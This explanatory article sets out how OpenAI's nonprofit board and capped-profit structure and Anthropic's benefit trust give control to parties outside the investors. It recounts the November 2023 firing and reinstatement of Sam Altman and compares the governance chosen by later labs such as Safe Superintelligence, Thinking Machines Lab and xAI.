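# Why AI startups founded after 2023 avoided nonprofit boards and benefit trusts

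## Who controls a startup, and what OpenAI and Anthropic did differently

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier AI labs, companies that develop, or are trying to develop, the most capable general AI models. Unlike most startups, both gave power over the company to people who were meant to have little or no financial stake in it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and the charity's board controlled the business. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and a trust acquired the right to choose a growing share of its directors. Both arrangements are mission locks, meaning legal arrangements that give control, or a veto, to people responsible for a company's mission rather than its profits.

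In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. Well-known labs founded since then, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, have kept control with their founders and investors, which is much closer to how startups normally work.

### The ordinary bargain

Most American startups that raise venture capital are Delaware corporations. Founders create a corporation by filing a charter, which Delaware calls a certificate of incorporation, with the state. The charter sets out the classes of shares and the votes each class carries, and the board cannot rewrite it alone. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. Whoever can elect a majority of the board can therefore indirectly replace the chief executive.

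Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, enforceable in court, to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its shareholders rather than for themselves. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may also look after customers or the public. But Anthropic, explaining its own structure in September 2023, pointed out that directors' incentives favor shareholders, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and directors often take part of their pay in shares.

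A startup's owners are mainly its founders, its employees and venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies hoping to sell them later for far more. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), the legal scholar Gad Weiss describes how control usually shifts from founders to investors. Founders control the whole board at first. The firm that leads each large round of investment then typically gets a seat, so after a few rounds founders and investors may have equal numbers, with a tie-breaking director whom both sides accept. Investors may later hold the majority.

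Votes also shift from founders to investors as a startup raises money. If founders begin with every share, and the company issues new shares in four rounds, each equal to a fifth of the total after that round, the founders end up with about 41 percent. Founders can end up with far less. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) cites the networking startup NetScaler, where one venture firm finished with 60 percent of the company and the founder with 3 percent.

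Investors who lack a majority usually bargain for vetoes over the biggest decisions, such as a sale of the company or a new round of financing. Weiss explains these terms as a response to two problems, that founders know more than investors about the technology and their own abilities, and that each side may be tempted to serve itself. An investor might want to block a round because the founders are favouring a firm that backed their last company. Founders worry that an investor will block a good offer to lead the round itself. The number of vetoes investors get depends on trust and on which side needs the other more.

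A startup's share classes determine how the money is split when it is sold. Founders and employees hold common shares. Investors hold preferred shares, which typically let them either take back what they put in before common shareholders receive anything, or convert to common shares and take a percentage. Suppose a firm pays $10 million for 20 percent of a startup. If the startup sells for $30 million, 20 percent would be only $6 million, so the firm takes its $10 million back. If the startup sells for $1 billion, the firm converts and collects $200 million. Venture investing depends on having no cap on this gain, because most startups fail and a few very large successes have to make up for the losses on the rest. Employees who accept low salaries in exchange for shares are making a similar bet.

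Founders in a strong position can sell most of their company and still keep a majority of the votes by holding supervoting shares, which carry many votes each. *AI Governance* (2026), an essay by the investment fund Variant, gives the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13 percent of the equity and a majority of the votes. If 13 of every 100 shares carry ten votes each and the other 87 carry one, the 13 have 130 of the 217 votes, or 60 percent. Founder control means any arrangement in which founders can win either the votes that elect directors or the votes of the board itself.

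However founders and investors settle these points, shareholders keep control. Even the tie-breaking director serves only as long as both sides are content, and settles disputes among people who all want the company to be worth more. A conventional for-profit is a company of this kind, in which shareholders elect the board, no outside body appoints directors, and there is no limit on returns.

### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

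OpenAI departed from this model in all three of the ways Weiss identifies: who holds control, how much the owners can earn, and which legal form the company takes.

OpenAI started as a nonprofit research lab with no owners. Its backers announced $1 billion in pledged donations in 2015, and it kept that structure for a little over three years. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a new structure, saying that it needed billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission (OpenAI, 2019). It created a new company, OpenAI LP, that could take investment and give employees something like startup equity. The original charity became a nonprofit parent, which is a charity whose board controls a for-profit company.

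Investors in OpenAI LP did not elect that board. According to Weiss, the charity's 2016 bylaws reportedly gave its directors the sole right to appoint and remove one another and to set the size of the board, though it is unclear how long those clauses stayed in force. In March 2019 the board had three members from the staff (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and five from outside. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

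Everyone who invested in OpenAI or took equity in it signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". (The Charter is a public statement of principles, not a corporate charter.) The warning appeared in large purple boxes at the top of the paperwork, so investors would have had difficulty claiming later that they had been misled.

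The same was true of Microsoft, which committed $1 billion in 2019 and much more afterwards. It eventually had a non-voting observer at board meetings. It became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can outperform people across a wide range of tasks, but Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology. The licence excluded AGI. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that the nonprofit's board could also determine when OpenAI had reached AGI. Directors whom Microsoft had not elected could therefore decide where its rights stopped.

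The attorneys general of the states where a charity is organised and operates can step in if its directors neglect the charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain, a 2025 campaign by AI researchers, legal scholars and former OpenAI employees, relied heavily on this point in arguing that full nonprofit control gave the public something it could enforce. This oversight is limited, though, because an attorney general can act against a breach of duty but has no vote on whether to release a model.

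### The hundredfold cap

OpenAI's second departure was its capped-profit structure, which limited how much an investor or employee could earn and directed any excess to the nonprofit. The limit for the first round of investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, was 100 times their investment.

An investor who put in $10 million can receive at most $1 billion. A payout of $600 million would fall below that cap, so the investor would keep all of it. If the stake would otherwise pay $1.5 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the remaining $500 million goes to the nonprofit.

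OpenAI expected to set lower multiples as it made progress, and it negotiated them with each investor. Weiss reports a rumour that Microsoft's 2019 investment had a cap of 20 times. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post that pieced the record together, reports that Altman put the cap at "single digits now" in 2021. With a cap of 20 times, the same $10 million stake would return at most $200 million, and $1.3 billion of a $1.5 billion payout would go to the nonprofit.

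In April 2023 Sutskever, by then chief scientist, explained the reasoning in an interview, Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023). He said it would have been preferable in a way for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until its mission was complete. But donors don't get their money back, and persuading people to donate enough for modern data centres is much harder than persuading them to invest. So OpenAI sold something closer to a bond than to a share. It had a "finite obligation" to its investors that would end once it was paid off, whereas a normal company's obligation never ends.

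Sutskever then said that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once investors and employees had received everything due to them, a consequence the 2019 announcement had not emphasized. He thought this might happen around the time computers became capable enough to cause very large economic disruption, and that this would be a good time for the change. Those who joined early got higher caps because they took more risk. Sutskever added that Altman held no equity, though the other founders did.

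Critics quoted by Weiss thought a cap of 100 times investors' money was too high for them to care about. For most possible futures the critics were right, because a holder whose stake grows fiftyfold has the same reasons to want profit as any other shareholder. The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, which its founders expected. They wrote in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff. The cap did not give anyone a vote. A company could cap its returns and still let investors elect the whole board, or leave returns uncapped and give investors no say in choosing the board.

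OpenAI also differed from most startups in its legal form. OpenAI LP was a partnership, and the business later became a limited liability company, OpenAI Global. By one estimate Weiss cites, only about 6 percent of American startups in the years up to 2020 were limited liability companies, largely because that form creates tax complications for venture funds and for employees with equity. But the members of such a company can rewrite or even remove its managers' fiduciary duties, so OpenAI could put in writing that the mission outranked returns without having to fit that priority within ordinary corporate law.

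### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic chose a form much closer to an ordinary corporation, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. PBCs are still rare among startups. Weiss cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, compared with roughly 50,000 venture investments in that period.

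Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a normal corporation with a few extra duties. It must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of its objectives for the benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has done. It does not have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

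The statute's requirement to "balance" interests is loose. A director meets it if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The statute doesn't give the mission any particular weight, so a board that considers the public benefit and then chooses the profitable course has nearly always complied.

Members of the public cannot sue, because directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company trades on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. In a private lab worth $50 billion, 2 percent is $1 billion, so in practice only founders and very large investors could bring a case. If the same lab listed its shares,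 $2 million would be enough. According to Variant, such a suit can win an order to change course but no damages, and no court has yet held a company to its public-benefit mission.

Shareholders can also drop a company's PBC status. The 2017 Delaware Code required a two-thirds vote to do this, but current law requires only a simple majority unless the company's charter sets a higher bar. Elon Musk's xAI, a benefit corporation under Nevada law, dropped the status within about a year of its founding.

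Variant and Weiss disagree about how much the PBC form adds. Variant holds that directors of an ordinary corporation cannot legally put a mission ahead of returns, and cites a 2010 case in which a Delaware court struck down a defence that Craigslist's founders had set up to protect the site's culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. Weiss thinks the danger is overstated, because courts rarely second-guess directors who can plausibly connect a decision to the company's long-term value. Both can be right, because a director who calls a safety delay good for the business in the long run is fairly secure in any corporation, while one who admits that it will cost shareholders money and wants to do it anyway is safer in a PBC. This added protection is useful, but only to directors who already want to act that way, and the form doesn't affect who elects them.

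### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its own legal form. It wrote in 2023 that PBC status let directors weigh the public interest but did not make them accountable to anyone other than shareholders. So it set out to create what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

The result was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the main example of a benefit trust. The trustees of a benefit trust have no financial stake in the company but can appoint some or most of its directors. Most trusts benefit named people, but this one is a purpose trust, which Delaware allows, and its purpose is the same as the public benefit in Anthropic's charter. Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". It was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company reworked the legal design in the meantime.

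The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which only the trust can hold. These shares carry almost no claim on the company's money, but they let the trust elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the trust would begin with one of the five board seats, then move to two and finally three, a majority. Investors in the round that closed in May 2023, and in later rounds, got a seat at the same time.

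The steps depended on both dates and fundraising milestones. The blog AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the state of Delaware in 2024 and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the trust was due to gain its second seat that July and its third in November. According to a clause that a reader quoted under a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, the final date was the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Investors would therefore lose the ability to elect most of the board sooner if Anthropic raised money faster.

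Five trustees exercise these powers. Anthropic's board picked the first group after a year-long search, including the head of the RAND Corporation (a policy research institute) and the founder of the Alignment Research Center (which works on AI safety). Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. They can ask Anthropic for information, but Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, but the trustees cannot veto the release of a model or the sale of the company. They have to act through the directors they elect.

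Anthropic justified this arrangement by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits that a deal imposes on people who took no part in it. People who would suffer from a catastrophic misuse of a company's technology cannot bargain with the company as its customers and suppliers can. Anthropic reasoned that the larger such effects are, the worse a board that answers only to shareholders will serve everyone else, and it thought AI's effects might be larger than any before. It expected the trustees to matter in rare, extreme decisions, such as whether to test a dangerous model thoroughly when a rival might get to market first, and to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions, where it saw little conflict between safety and profit. The slow phase-in followed from the same reasoning, since a small company has little effect on outsiders and, Anthropic thought, runs better with fewer people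 in charge.

Anthropic did not cap investors' returns as OpenAI had. It also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows as the trust gains board seats. Anthropic called this a failsafe and described the whole design as an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

The charter added some protection. AI Lab Watch found that amending the charter's provisions on the trust also requires approval from at least 75 percent of the board. On a board of five that means four directors, so once the trust has elected three, at least two of them would have to agree. But the separate trust agreement, which also governed what shareholders could do, was not public, so outsiders could not tell how strong the protection was.

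In the autumn of 2023, Anthropic's trust had much less power than OpenAI's nonprofit board. The trust was entitled to only one of five board seats at that point, and shareholders could overrule its decisions, though with difficulty. OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete control of the company, and investors could not vote to remove any director. Both companies have since changed their structures. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, still under the nonprofit's control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the trust has a board majority and a single founders' share is to carry 50.1 percent of the general vote.

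## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outside directors needed one more vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever gave it to them.

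Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified to this in October 2025, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, another co-founder. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one after several directors left in quick succession. One of them, Reid Hoffman, left in March 2023, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

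Sutskever wanted the three outside directors to fire Altman. After he had talked with them, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for evidence. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

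### Five days

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. At noon the next day they told Altman he was fired, and OpenAI (2023) immediately announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in doing its job. The directors gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers.

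Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing from Murati only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to court documents reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire. The venture capital firms, none of which had a board seat, heard nothing in advance. In *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, Mathews (2023) found no sign of a "key man" clause in the investment papers, which would protect investors if a particular executive left.

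OpenAI's executives then met the board and warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which they said would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer fitted OpenAI's legal structure, in which the directors' duty was to the mission rather than to the survival of the business, but it appalled many of the staff. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that this was not such a case.

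That weekend the board also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting them in charge. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. He did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended quickly, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

By Sunday Altman was back at OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Murati was trying to rehire him. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team (Microsoft, 2023).

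On Monday, employees signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign, and warning that they "may choose to resign" and follow the two men to Microsoft if the directors refused (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). One of them was Sutskever, who had publicly apologized for his part in the firing after a weekend of growing pressure from colleagues. At a trial in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026).

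The remaining directors held out for another day. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive, with a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat; Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not rejoin the board. The new board promised an independent review. On 29 November OpenAI confirmed these terms and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board. Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees.

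### Why a board with full legal power lost

Removing Altman and Brockman had left a board of four, so the other three directors still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. Investors couldn't dismiss them. Some investors explored legal action, and Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit, but neither step could reinstate Altman. The directors could lawfully have kept Shear for as long as they liked.

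But they could not make anyone work for him. OpenAI's value depended on a few hundred people who knew how to build its models. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). If every signatory had left, the board would have controlled a company with 23 employees.

Employees rarely carry out a threat like this, because people who leave a startup usually give up their unvested equity, the shares they would earn only by staying longer. They also lose their colleagues and the computers they need. Microsoft's offer removed most of these losses. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of taking in OpenAI's team at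 roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. That averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, though individual amounts would have varied enormously. It isn't clear how much of this the staff knew when they signed, but they knew that Microsoft would hire any of them who wanted to come.

OpenAI also depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train its models and run them for customers. Microsoft depended less on OpenAI surviving as a company. On the day of the firing, Nadella said that a long-term agreement gave Microsoft "full access to everything we need", and he testified in 2026 that the technology would not simply have disappeared if OpenAI had imploded. Microsoft still wanted to avoid that outcome. Nadella said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than watching them go to a competitor. If the talks failed,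 however, Microsoft could expect to end up with much of the staff and technology, while the directors would be left with very little of either.

OpenAI also needed money. A former employee described it to Platformer as "a money incinerator", and Altman had been raising more. The venture firms had less leverage than Microsoft because they had mostly bought shares from existing holders rather than funding the company directly. But they were about to buy more shares from employees.

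When the board fired Altman, OpenAI was in the final stages of a tender offer, an organized sale of stock held by employees and others to investors. Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so a tender offer may be their only chance for years to turn equity into cash. A group led by the venture firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of OpenAI stock, and possibly more, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, by Clark, Holmes and Victor, reported that the firing put the deal in doubt. If 770 employees had shared $1 billion equally, each would have received about $1.3 million, though their stakes differed widely and other holders could sell too. The sale was back on track as soon as Altman returned, according to The Information.

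Most employees therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but many were also loyal to him, and the board had given them almost no explanation for firing him. Sutskever, who held equity, also signed the letter, but testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. Any of these motives could have led employees to sign, and the evidence doesn't show which ones did.

No one found out whether the staff would have carried out their threat to leave. On Monday the directors were reportedly prepared to test it. But if the staff had left, the directors could not have undone the damage, whereas they could end the crisis at any time by backing down.

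The directors could reverse Altman's firing without changing any legal document, because they had the power to appoint a chief executive and to fill seats on their own board. They used those powers to bring him back and choose their successors. The nonprofit still controlled the company afterwards, and investors still had no votes. GeekWire found that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it approval rights over mergers, dissolution and changes of structure, but not over the choice of chief executive. Informal control, meaning the power that comes from supplying what a company cannot do without, settled the matter.

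In text messages about the new board, Altman asked Nadella on Tuesday whether a particular candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella answered "No". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who had once run Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for Microsoft's opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The board was legally free to do so, but people negotiating to save OpenAI had little reason to choose directors whom its main supplier opposed.

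Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, thought giving Summers so much say over Altman's future was "too risky", but Altman accepted Summers anyway. The departing directors still had some bargaining power because nobody could lawfully replace them without their cooperation. The final terms kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman off it, and included an investigation.

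### The outside review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee of the board, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not the full report.

The law firm WilmerHale concluded that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down. It ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's work, its finances, and its statements to investors, customers and partners. The firm also found that the board's public statement on 17 November had accurately described its reasons.

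WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing, found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that the board had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever supported this account in his testimony, where he called the process "rushed", blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way.

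WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board does not need to prove misconduct before it replaces a chief executive. The new board relied on the review to endorse Altman's return and give him back his board seat.

The review deserves some weight because the lawyers had access to far more evidence than the public did. But Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the directors' complaints. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence, though he was too removed from the investigation to judge.

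### The directors' account, and what remains disputed

Toner gave her fullest public explanation on a podcast in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board", as Fortune (2024) reported. He could always offer an innocent explanation for any single case, she said, but all four directors eventually concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", as Gizmodo quoted her. She rejected the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. At the 2026 trial she again attributed the firing to a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause.

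Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she and McCauley both said they learned about from Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release. The two sides largely agree on what happened but disagree about whether the board should have been told.

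Altman denies the broader charge, and testified in 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Murati had tried to rehire Altman during the crisis, but she supported the directors on this point, testifying that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

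The main weakness in the directors' case is how little they checked. Sutskever admitted that he had taken several of the memo's claims from Murati without speaking to the people involved, and that he knew of no other director who had spoken to them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The claims may still be true, and Toner and McCauley also had complaints based on their own dealings with Altman. But the lack of checking left the board poorly prepared to explain its decision. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear reason from the directors, and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

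Trust and safety were also harder to separate than WilmerHale's finding implies. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about the general counsel's view on a safety review for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever later conceded that he knew of this only second-hand. No dangerous product seems to have prompted the firing, and Shear, the interim chief executive, said at the time that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. But the directors were supposed to oversee a technology that OpenAI considered potentially dangerous, and they depended on Altman to tell them what the company was doing. If they were right that they could not believe him, they could not do that job, even if nothing unsafe had happened yet.

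The crisis suggests that a board independent of investors can endanger the company it controls, and also that such a board cannot enforce its decisions when the staff and the main supplier refuse to accept them. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) mentions the facts behind both lessons.

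## The structures that AI labs founded since then have chosen

Two of the people closest to the crisis later started their own labs. Sutskever, whose vote made Altman's removal possible, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Murati, who was interim chief executive for a weekend, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. As far as public reports show, neither company gave a nonprofit, a trust or any other outside body the power to choose directors.

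To compare a newer lab with OpenAI and Anthropic as they stood in 2023, it is enough to know its legal form, who elects its directors, and whether it caps returns. Labs tend to announce their legal form and say little about the other two. Some of the missing information is easy to get because every corporation files its charter with a state. AI Lab Watch obtained Anthropic's from Delaware. A charter shows whether a company is a PBC, how many votes each class of shares carries, and whether any director has extra votes. But founders and investors usually divide the board seats in a private agreement, so charters would still leave gaps. Most of what outsiders know about the newer labs comes from journalists and the companies' own statements.

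### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. In their founding statement, they wrote that the company's only aim was to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely. They said that "our team, investors, and business model are all aligned" with that aim, and that the business model would keep the company "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", but they did not explain how. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, pointed out that they had not revealed whether SSI would cap its profits as OpenAI did.

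That September, Reuters wrote in a report carried by Business Day that SSI "has a regular for-profit structure". It contrasted this with OpenAI's unorthodox structure, which OpenAI had adopted for safety reasons but which had made it possible to remove Altman. "Regular" implies that SSI has no nonprofit parent, that its returns are uncapped and that its shareholders elect the directors. But Reuters did not attribute the description to anyone at SSI or report how many board seats the investors received.

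The founders probably held most of the shares at that point. SSI had just raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, which would have given investors a fifth of the company, or a sixth if the $5 billion excluded the new money. The rest would have belonged to the founders and a staff of about ten. Founders with holdings this large can outvote all the investors combined without supervoting shares, unless they have signed away some of that power. Gross also ran one of the investors, NFDG, in partnership with Nat Friedman. Later rounds will have reduced the founders' percentage. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026. SSI has not disclosed how the votes are now divided.

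SSI's promised insulation therefore seems to depend on who its investors are. Gross told Reuters that the company wanted investors who "understand, respect and support our mission" and would accept a couple of years of research before SSI had anything to sell. The other investors included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and DST Global, which are large venture firms with ordinary obligations to the people whose money they manage. OpenAI also chose sympathetic investors, but it made them sign an agreement that its mission came before their returns. SSI may have asked for a similar agreement, though it hasn't said so. Without one, SSI would depend on its investors remaining patient.

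### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati set up Thinking Machines Lab as a public benefit corporation, according to eWeek. It launched with about 30 researchers and engineers, many of them from OpenAI, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and Barret Zoph, a former vice president of research there. The company said it would help people adapt AI systems to their own needs, lay the groundwork for more capable systems, and publish research and code. Anthropic has the same legal form, but the two companies' directors get their power in very different ways.

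In spring 2025, The Information obtained documents that Thinking Machines had shared with potential investors in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Under the proposed terms, Murati's vote on the board would equal the votes of all the other directors combined, plus one.

If there are *n* directors, Murati has *n* votes and the others have *n* − 1 between them. On a board of five, for example, she has five of the nine votes. She therefore wins by one vote even if every other director disagrees with her, however many directors there are.

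Founders who want a safe board majority normally negotiate the right to fill most of the seats, but this works only while their appointees stay loyal. Altman lost his job because a fellow insider, Sutskever, voted with the outside directors. Under Murati's terms, Altman would have held six of the 11 votes on that six-member board, and with Brockman's support he would have defeated the motion to remove him seven to four.

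Weighted votes of this kind are rare. Greg Sands, a venture investor for 25 years, said in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) that he had never seen one until another deal the month before. He thought it addressed a familiar problem for founders, whose investors gain board seats round after round until they outnumber everyone else. Another investor, Nnamdi Okike, expected few firms to accept such terms, because the other directors would lose any real say in decisions such as when to sell the company. Garfinkle also noted that the terms may not last, because investors in the next round can insist on a more normal board if the company's performance disappoints.

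Under the second term, the founding team's shares would carry 100 times the votes of standard shares. The team would then have half of the votes if it held one share in every 101, or just under 1 percent of the company. The percentages below show how quickly founders' voting power grows with the number of votes per share.

| Founders' share of the company | Their votes at 1 per share | Their votes at 10 per share | Their votes at 100 per share |
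|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50.3% |
| 3% | 3% | 24% | 76% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 41% | 41% | 87% | 99% |

The bottom row matches the founders in the earlier example of four funding rounds. NetScaler's founder, who finished with 3 percent, would have had about three-quarters of the vote with 100 votes a share and about a quarter with ten.

Murati needs both terms to secure her position. Her board vote lets her decide what the board does, including whether to replace the chief executive, but shareholders elect the board and could vote her off it. The founding team's extra votes prevent investors from doing that, but may not protect Murati from her own colleagues, because the votes belong to the team as a group. If enough founders turned against her, they could in principle join the investors and elect someone else, unless they had agreed in advance how to vote.

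It isn't certain that the final deal included either term. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported in June that the round had gone ahead, led by Andreessen Horowitz, and the company declined to comment. The evidence for the terms still comes from The Information's reporting during the negotiations.

If the terms did survive, Murati alone can decide how the PBC's board balances profit against the public benefit. She could hold back a profitable model that she thought unsafe without the investors being able to outvote her, or release it over the objections of every other director. A lawsuit over that balance would have required a 2 percent stake, worth roughly $240 million at the mid-2025 valuation. Few people besides the founders and the lead investors are likely to own that much.

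### xAI's benefit status

Musk started xAI before the OpenAI crisis, so the company's original form cannot have been a response to the crisis. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business registry, dates X.AI Corp.'s formation to 9 March 2023. The registry listed the company under "Domestic Corporation (78)", which doesn't by itself establish whether it had benefit status at formation.

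Later in the year, xAI was a for-profit benefit corporation whose stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder. A company could meet that purpose by doing almost anything useful, whereas Anthropic's stated benefit at least concerns AI.

According to The Decoder, Nevada required xAI to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and to publish a report, neither of which Delaware requires. But xAI never delivered the annual reports, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which drew on a CNBC investigation.

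State filings show that xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, at most 14 months after its formation. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its mission. xAI did not publicize the change. A year later, one of Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff, was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation, and CNBC concluded that he seemed unaware of the change.

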